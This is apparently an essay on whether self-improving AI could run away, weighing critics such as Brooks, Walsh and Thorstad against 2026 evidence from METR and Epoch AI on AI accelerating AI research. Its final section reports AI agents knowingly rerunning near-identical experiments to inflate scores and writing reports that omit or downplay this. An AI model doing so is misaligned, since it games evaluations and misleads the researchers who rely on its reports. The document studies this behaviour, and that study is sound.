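Researchers who disagreed with Hawking, Musk and Gates made three objections, sometimes in the same article: human-level AI is far off, AI has no will of its own, and self-improvement will not become a runaway process. A reader can accept any one and reject the others. Only the objection about self-improvement contradicts any of the four premises. It denies premise 2, that each improvement will make the next come as soon or sooner. Human-level AI could be far off without contradicting the premises, because none of them includes a date. They don't require AI to have a will either, because a machine could surpass people by doing what its owners asked.

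### Brooks and Etzioni on the distance to human-level AI

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. On 11 November 2014, three weeks before Hawking spoke to the BBC, Robohub published his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" and advised everyone to relax.

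Brooks used the Roomba to show how little machines understood. It could find its way around rearranged furniture, avoid falling down the stairs and circle over a dirty patch until it was clean. He thought it had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world. But it did not know that people or houses existed, and it treated a person as one more obstacle.

Brooks didn't expect faster computers to close this gap. Engineers had built winged aircraft for over a century before they got one to land on a branch as birds do, and they succeeded mainly because they had worked out the mathematics of stalling. A malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks thought developing these abilities would take, "most likely, centuries", and that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality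 of a lizard in thirty years.

The same essay gives a good reason to distrust that estimate. It cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were no different from other people's, and both groups tended to choose a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing. If so, "centuries" was also a guess, and human-level AI could arrive sooner or later than that, so not knowing the date is a poor reason to relax.

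In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) explained why people overestimate AI. When a person labels a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy", we can assume that they know what babies look like and where this one is in the picture. A program that produced the same label in 2014 had neither piece of knowledge, and might have labeled a grotesque collage of body parts a baby. He compared people who feared runaway AI to someone who sees a more efficient car engine and concludes that warp drives are coming soon.

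This is a sensible warning about programs that do one thing, but it applies less as programs become more general. It also matters little to premise 1, which requires only that machines be good at designing AI. If an AI produces better designs than any engineer, its successors will be better whether or not it understands its work as a person would.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, supported his doubts with test results. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an October 2016 interview in Scientific American, he described a $50,000 prize for software that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions. The best programs often took shortcuts. If a question was whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could pick the bat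 because "iron" and "electricity" often appear in the same documents.

Etzioni put human-level AI at least 25 years away. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense. None of them expected it within ten years, 67% chose 25 years or more, and 25% said never. Etzioni criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys, but he used one himself to argue against Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that *Superintelligence* had been influential for its explanation of the danger, not its timeline, and that Etzioni's survey did not address that explanation.

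AI can now do most of what Brooks and Etzioni said it could not. Etzioni said in 2016 that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. Language models now do this routinely. In 2019 Aristo, a program from his institute, correctly answered more than 90% of the eighth-grade multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. Image software can now trace the outline of the baby in the photograph.

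Brooks's point about hands has held up better. In November 2026 Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, still lists AI that acts through a physical body among the field's open grand challenges. In a later lecture Etzioni quoted Brooks's advice to anyone worried about the Terminator, which was to close the door. That advice doesn't address software that designs other software, which has no need to open doors. Brooks's comparison with a lizard has become hard to apply, since a language model can draft a contract but lacks a lizard's physical skills, such as catching flies.

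### Intelligence without a will

Intelligence differs from autonomy because a machine can be very good at solving problems without ever choosing one for itself. Etzioni relied on this difference when he said that a hundred self-driving cars were not going to get together and decide to take the White House. Brooks likewise wrote that deep learning does not give a machine intent or overarching goals.

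The objection concerns the further claim that machines would harm people. It works well against film robots that turn on their makers out of resentment, but less well against the argument Hawking took from Omohundro in 2015, in which a goal people give a machine can lead to harm without any ill will.

Etzioni's own example of a present danger also involves harm that nobody intended. A bank's software may discriminate by race even if race is not one of its variables, because it uses postcodes, which predict the same outcomes. Etzioni wanted researchers to build "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other programs for such behaviour.

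Engineers can also add autonomy, and companies have good reason to let software plan and carry out long jobs unsupervised. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading models were beginning to show forms of autonomy associated with the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

Etzioni said AI could "absolutely" spell doom for the human race over a thousand years or an indefinite future, but he thought this should not distract people from the issues of jobs and weapons. He added that Hawking, Musk and Gates always included a qualifier such as "eventually" or "could", which then got lost. That is true of Hawking's remark about the end of the human race, but not of his prediction that machines would overtake people.

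### Kurzweil's optimism

Ray Kurzweil accepted the rapid progress that Brooks and Etzioni doubted, but rejected the alarm for other reasons. In *Don't fear artificial intelligence* (Time, 19 December 2014), he predicted human-level AI by 2029, though he thought most practitioners expected it to take several decades.

His main reason was that AI would be "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands" rather than controlled by one or two groups, as in the films. He wrote that a child in Africa with a smartphone had better access to knowledge than the US president had twenty years earlier. He predicted that within a decade AI would enhance virtually everyone's mental abilities. This is an objection to premise 4, because people who use AI improve along with it.

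But people can have access to AI without controlling it. People who searched the web on their phones in 2014, for example, were using computers that belonged to a few large companies. And as with brain implants, enhancement helps people compete only while the machines still depend on them.

Kurzweil's other reason was the precedent of a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists assessed the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, and drew up safety guidelines. He reported no significant problems in the 39 years since. This shows that researchers can agree on precautions early and keep to them. However, the organisms in those laboratories did not design their own successors, so biologists had decades to revise the guidelines as they learned. Kurzweil's early date for human-level AI left AI researchers fifteen years to do the same.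 Hawking later warned that the necessary research might take decades, and if he was right, Kurzweil's forecast is more a cause for alarm than a reassurance.

### Walsh's case against a runaway

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, also expected machines to surpass people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) quotes Hawking's words to the BBC and predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he disputes Hawking's claim that AI would redesign itself at an "ever increasing rate". He defines the singularity as the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding the human level by orders of magnitude. He thinks this is improbable and that people might have to program much of the progress themselves, "painfully".

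Walsh grants that superhuman AI is coming, so most of his case does not depend on what AI could do in 2016. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answers each of Walsh's six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Yampolskiy had published much the same arguments as Walsh a year before him, but leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen.

### The fast-thinking dog and the human level

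Walsh's first argument, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which faster thinking may not replace. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours, so it might learn to play decently with thousands of years of training. He also notes that Intel's 286 processor, a chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster.

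The chip example works only if someone has already written the speech-recognition program, because extra speed can make a slow solution fast but cannot supply a missing one. Walsh is therefore right about the dog, and his argument counts against Hawking's reliance on the doubling of computer speed. It is much weaker when applied to a machine that can already do research, because speed then multiplies an ability the machine has.

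Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point, since human intelligence is one stretch of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. He asks whether the machine must pass the average person or the smartest human who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin, he writes, taught us that we are less special than we would like to believe. Some people answer that only humans can design new intelligence, but he points out that this assumes we are clever enough to start runaway self-improvement, which is the question in dispute.

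Yampolskiy's answer uses the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person following rules, with unlimited time and paper, can compute exactly what a universal computer can. On this view, the human level is special because it is the level of universal computation. But the home computers of the 1980s were also universal, given enough memory, and none began to improve itself.

A better answer is that the human level matters because humans now do AI research, and a company can run many copies of a machine that does it as well as they do. The machine has to match AI researchers, not the average person or Einstein, and nothing special need happen inside it when it reaches that level.

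### Skill at a task and skill at improving

Walsh argues that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and objects, but "the deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves," he wrote. People had made every improvement by hard work. Humans, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

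Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it will improve its successor if improvement is possible. This repeats Good's definition and doesn't explain how a machine would become so skilled at research. Yampolskiy concedes that the possibility of such improvement is speculative, and calls this objection probably the strongest of the six.

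The distinction is sound, but it is limited because improving AI is itself a task that engineers can train a machine to do. Walsh does not discuss this limit. Nobody had built a speech recogniser to improve deep learning, which is why it did not do so.

Engineers have since built systems that do. Ord lists several early cases, including work from 2016 in which AI found better methods of adjusting neural networks during training. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent based on a language model, found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Walsh's sentence about deep learning is therefore out of date, though the gain is small, since halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

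A narrower version of his distinction still holds. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, current systems demonstrably lack research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. Axios likewise reported that humans still chose the research goals and checked the results. An agent that can speed up an existing training method may still be unable to invent a new one, so the two abilities need separate tests.

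### Gains that halve each time

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is the most direct attack on premise 2. He writes that improvements in AI projects are usually plentiful and easy at first, then very difficult. A machine might improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed level. He calculates that if each generation improves by only half as much as the last, the system will never more than double its intelligence.

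Suppose a machine's intelligence starts at 1, and the first redesign adds ½, the next ¼, the one after that ⅛, and so on. After *n* redesigns, its intelligence is 2 − (½)ⁿ, which gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it. Every machine in the series is better than its designer, as Good required, but there is no intelligence explosion.

Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose sum eventually passes any number. However, the sum grows extremely slowly.

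| Number of redesigns | Each gain is half the last | Gains of ½, ⅓, ¼, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 3.02 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.20 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 14.4 |

At one redesign a day, a million redesigns would take about 2,700 years. Reaching 100 times the starting level would take more than 10⁴³ redesigns. The harmonic series is a counterexample to the claim that shrinking gains must have a limit, but it models an explosion only if the redesigns also come faster and faster.

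Ord calculates that if every redesign took half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, even harmonic gains would pass every level by a fixed date. With Walsh's halving gains, intelligence stays below 2 however quickly the redesigns come. On Yudkowsky's schedule, if the first redesign took a year, the tenth would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. Ord thinks redesign cycles very likely have a minimum length, so he would not expect Yampolskiy's series to explode in practice either.

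A limit on machine intelligence may still be far above the human level. In Walsh's example, each gain is half the one before, so the total gain stays just under twice the first. The limit is a doubling only because his first gain is one half. If the first redesign of a human-level machine made it fifty times as intelligent, halving gains would take it to almost 99 times. Such a machine would never undergo a singularity as Walsh defines it, but people could not compete with it, and Hawking's conclusion requires only that. Even a machine twice as capable as a person would be formidable if its owners could run millions of copies.

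Neither side had good data in 2016 on how fast gains shrink. Walsh cited the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who had set up Etzioni's institute. Allen argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. Bostrom would call this rising recalcitrance. Yampolskiy thought it "just as possible" that a machine's discoveries would have a growing effect as the machine improved, but he gave no evidence that the two outcomes were equally likely.

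### Limits and hard problems

Any machine must obey the laws of physics, and Walsh suggests that intelligence may have limits of its own. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He accepts that humans may not be close to such a limit, but sees little reason to think it is far above human intelligence.

Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice. He also suggests that physical constants may change over time, a much more speculative claim that his argument does not need. Dunbar's number supports him, because it comes from a correlation between primates' brain size and group size. It is a limit on brains of a certain size, and engineers can build larger machines. Walsh's own forecast of superhuman AI also implies that the limit is at least somewhat above the human level.

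Still, an intelligence explosion could end well before it reached the limits of physics. Silicon chips and neural networks may impose ceilings, and Ord points out that training data may also lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. Nobody knows where these ceilings lie, so they are more a reason to be uncertain about how far AI will go than a reason to expect it to stop near human ability.

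Walsh's last argument concerns computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a program has to try every possible order of 20 items. A computer 4,096 times as fast, which is the increase over 18 years by Hawking's figures, could handle only 22 items in the same time. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case of them, however fast it runs.

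Walsh admits that these results mostly describe the worst case, and that much of AI consists of finding good approximate answers. He adds that for some problems even a superhuman machine could not find a good approximation. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Yampolskiy's argument is better, because people face the same limits and the comparison is between machines and people. Complexity would stop self-improvement only if designing better AI were one of these intractable problems. Bengio's suggestion of a wall of growing complexity implies that it is, but nobody has shown this.

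### Thorstad on ideas and bottlenecks

Walsh explains how self-improvement could stall, and Thorstad adds evidence that research usually does slow down. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

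Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that continued growth of this kind would make it infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to give strong reasons for expecting the acceleration to last, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not. He notes that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

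*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contains the best reply. It accepts that ideas get harder to find, but adds that better algorithms also make AI a better researcher. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms would by itself raise annual progress by only 0.4%. Percentage growth would then slow down, as Thorstad expects. With ideas getting harder to find at the same rate, growth would speed up if AI's better research ability added another 0.7%, for a total of 1.1%, but would still slow down if it added only 0.5%, for a total of 0.9%.

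The fishing pond analogy alone therefore does not settle the question, but the same paper's rough calculation favours Thorstad for now. Each small step in capability would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been only about 9%, though it has been rising.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is that one step that cannot go faster limits the whole process, just as a faster computer can speed up a task only so much when a person must do part of it. In AI research that step may be the experiments, depending on how easily extra thinking can replace computing power. The argument does not depend on how hard ideas are to find.

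The evidence so far is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how easily thought can replace computing power, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When it counts raw computing power, thought replaces it easily, with an elasticity of about 2.6. When it counts the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, the elasticity is about zero, so extra thought without extra experiments would bring no progress. Because the estimates rest on only 27 observations, and on the assumption that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, they cannot settle whether the bottleneck is real.

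Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. He invites defenders of the singularity to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and writes that nobody has yet named a plausible one.

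Ord shows that the chess result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so each 500-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about eighteen. He also describes the time horizon, which the research organisation METR bases on the length of the computer tasks that AI can complete. This measure has grown exponentially in recent years, which partly meets Thorstad's challenge. But Ord warns that a system could have an infinite time horizon and still lack human abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from a few examples.

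Thorstad was still making his case in October 2025, in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He argues against the strong claim that growth will accelerate until machines exceed people by orders of magnitude, and he regards even a doubling of intelligence every two years as too slow for many versions of it. Hawking's conclusion requires only a weaker claim. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the pace then stays constant. That would not be an explosion, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. Neither Walsh's arguments nor Thorstad's rule out this case.

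## How far AI had sped up AI research at Anthropic by 2026

Walsh, Yampolskiy and Thorstad argued from chess programs, crop yields and computer chips because they had no figures from a laboratory where machines did much of the research. By 2026 Anthropic was close to being such a laboratory. Staff of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, worked there from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to grade the result.

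### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

Anthropic gave METR test scores for models it had not released, measures of how efficiently it trained them, headcounts, code counts, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. It held back a few items it considered too sensitive. In return, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

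METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR wrote that much of this material could plausibly be read in several ways, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

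METR is at least fairly independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Two years of progress in one

The main published evidence comes from a single index, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends partly on three models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July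 and October. An earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's headline figure of about two is a judgement based on all the evidence, including the part that Anthropic removed. METR's staff disagreed somewhat, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

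Ord reads the index differently. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's findings, Rodriguez reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence it could not publish, rather than on the index. This explains why METR is more confident than Ord, but outsiders who can't see that evidence have little reason to share METR's confidence.

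METR acknowledged that it might have overestimated the change in other ways. Anthropic's progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The index also favours tasks that a program can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. Anthropic has not released comparable data. But the index can also miss real gains. Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematical tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

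### How much of the change AI caused

METR credits AI with most of the acceleration, and its best guess, according to Rodriguez, is about 80%. It reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic was using more computing power for training every year, but that growth had not sped up, so it could not explain the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, and METR thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025, but they don't explain why it continued. The timing also fits, since the change began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

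Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. Those who used the best internal model said they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what staff had said about an earlier model a few months before. Such answers deserve little trust, because software developers in an experiment that METR ran in early 2025 believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reported in February that the results of a follow-up study left out developers and tasks that AI may have helped most, so the true gain could have been much larger than the measured one.

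AI mostly assisted human researchers. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter that way, under supervision. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, said that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Machines were therefore not yet better than people at the whole job of designing AI, as premise 1 predicts they will become.

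By 2026, AI had already sped up some parts of AI research at Anthropic. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes an internal test of how much a model can speed up a piece of code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

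### The risk reports and Anthropic's threshold

Before METR's visit, the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

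METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. This criticism matters more for Hawking's argument, because anyone who watches only for full automation will miss the stage at which people working with AI already do research much faster. METR later found that this stage had been reached.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but said it believed the research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The public version of the report put the increase in the pace of progress at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. The public statement was true but didn't show how close the figure was to two, and METR concluded that the report understated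 the acceleration.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. According to Rodriguez, the company has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

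The distinction between expected and observed has some basis. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI has made research 1.67 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. However, the comparison period already included some help from AI, and counting that would raise the figure. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already passed the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible for safety, since a company that waited for a full year of measurements would act a year late. But a forecast by the company that makes the models adds little to the evidence for premise 2.

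### Eight times the code

The best-known figure about Anthropic's use of AI is older than METR's assessment. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Accounts of the post repeat the eightfold figure but use different baselines. Fortune (2026) compares the output with the years before 2025, and HotHardware with 2024 alone. The post also reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase as of May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

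Anthropic acknowledged that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if every line were as good as before, writing code is only part of research. Someone also has to choose a question, design the experiment, wait for it to run and interpret the result.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and five for everything else. If coding becomes eight times as fast, it takes about 0.6 weeks, and the whole project takes 5.6 weeks, which is 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other five weeks would remain, so the project could never go more than twice as fast. In general, if coding takes up a share *c* of the project and becomes *s* times as fast, the project becomes 1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*s*) times as fast.

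| Coding's share of the job | Speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5 |

If every project needs the same amount of code as before, as the example assumes, a team that finishes 1.78 times as many projects writes 1.78 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, so either their projects now use far more code, or much of the new code contributes little.

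### Kwa's estimate

Thomas Kwa of METR used this fact to estimate how much more research each person was getting done. Kwa (2026) stresses that the modelling assumptions are his own and that some colleagues disagree with them. In his simplest model, research depends on code and other work, and researchers can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If the two matter equally, output is the square root of their product, so eight times the code with no change in other work produces √8, or about 2.83, times the research.

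Nobody knows how well code can replace other work, but Kwa found that this hardly affects the answer. He described the ease of replacement with σ, the measure economists apply to research labour and computing power, and calculated what each value would imply if code output had risen eightfold.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
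| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 (easy to replace) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to the other work as coding gets faster. They can then produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding has become far more productive, which leaves them a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

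The eightfold figure may be too high, because AI can make code longer. In METR's 2025 experiment, the code that developers added to finish a task was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same work, near the middle of that range, the real increase is 4.4-fold. With that lower figure, a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code gives a gain per person of between 1.84 and 2.08.

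People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's model assumes that people divide their time in the way that is best for research, but he admits that coding with AI may just be more fun. Taking all this into account, his central estimate is about 2.5.

The pace of research rises by less than each researcher's productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, in which the pace rises with the 0.55th power of the speed-up in labour. If each person becomes 2.83 times as productive, research becomes 1.77 times as fast. (The similarity to the 1.78 in the coding example is a coincidence.) To double the pace, each person would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

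The same formula partly explains how staff could report a twelvefold gain while the index showed a twofold one. But twelve times the labour would still make research nearly four times as fast, which is above the highest figure METR considered likely. The staff's answers are probably too high, perhaps because a survey question about productivity leads people to think mostly of the tasks AI does best.

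### One step or a growing speed-up

Under Premise 2, each improvement will make the next come as soon or sooner. A doubling of the pace over one year is compatible with three different futures. Anthropic might have had a single jump in ability and then returned to its old pace. It might have moved to a faster pace and stayed there. Or the pace might keep rising, for example by doubling every year. The table gives progress in years at the old pace.

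| Time since the change | Single jump | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 4 | 6 | 14 |

After one year, the totals are identical. Only the last column describes the runaway Hawking meant by an ever increasing rate. The middle column meets the weaker half of premise 2, because the index keeps rising by equal amounts over equal intervals.

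Progress had sped up by a similar amount before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem before they answer. People invented them, and AI did little of the research at the time. A doubling in the pace of progress is therefore not by itself a sign of self-improvement, and METR's case depends on its argument about the cause.

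More scores over a longer period would help most, if they include unreleased models and the computing power behind each one. If Ord is right about Mythos, later models of similar size should fall back towards the old trend. Researchers can tell a steady pace from a rising one by fitting several curves to the same scores and seeing which fits best. Epoch AI has done this for AI capabilities in general with eight curves, the slowest of which rises at a constant rate. Anthropic's three internal models within four months are too few for such a test.

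The series for code is slightly longer and doesn't clearly show a growing speed-up. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so it more than doubled and then rose by 38%. Kwa, who treats the trend as exponential, notes that the last figure may cover only about half the quarter, which would explain part of the slowdown but not all of it.

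Researchers could also measure how much each new model adds to research. The cleanest test would take AI away from randomly chosen teams and compare their progress with everyone else's, but METR has already found developers too attached to AI to allow such an experiment. Even a good measurement would have to be considered together with the returns to software research, and existing estimates of those returns fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

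If coding is half the job, making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job 1.78 times, and making it infinitely faster would raise that only to 2. A speed-up from coding alone must therefore level off, and it can keep growing only if AI takes over more of the other half. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's research taste, which matters for the original research that Epoch AI tested in October 2026. The clearest sign that AI is moving beyond coding is that Claude was doing a quarter of research work from beginning to end by August, though that figure doesn't show how much of the work required research taste.

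METR looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms, and found no significant obstacle. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles from the published report.

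## Tests of whether AI agents can do original AI research

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled covers only tasks with a clear goal and a way to grade the result. The threshold Hawking gave on Reddit in 2015 was an AI that is better than people at designing AI. That is more demanding, because a designer also has to choose what to try when nobody knows what will work. In 2026 two groups came close to testing this ability. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, and a team based at Princeton University gave agents research questions whose answers nobody had published.

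### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI based its test on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a successful technique that human researchers had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is a form of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. According to Owen and Bye in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, but no internet access. The models had to come up with a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to change.

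GPT-5.6 Sol improved slightly on the existing technique, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary only by chance, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level, as with the best of ten embryos. The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only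 in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A researcher who delegates a project to such a model has to check everything, which uses up much of the time saved.

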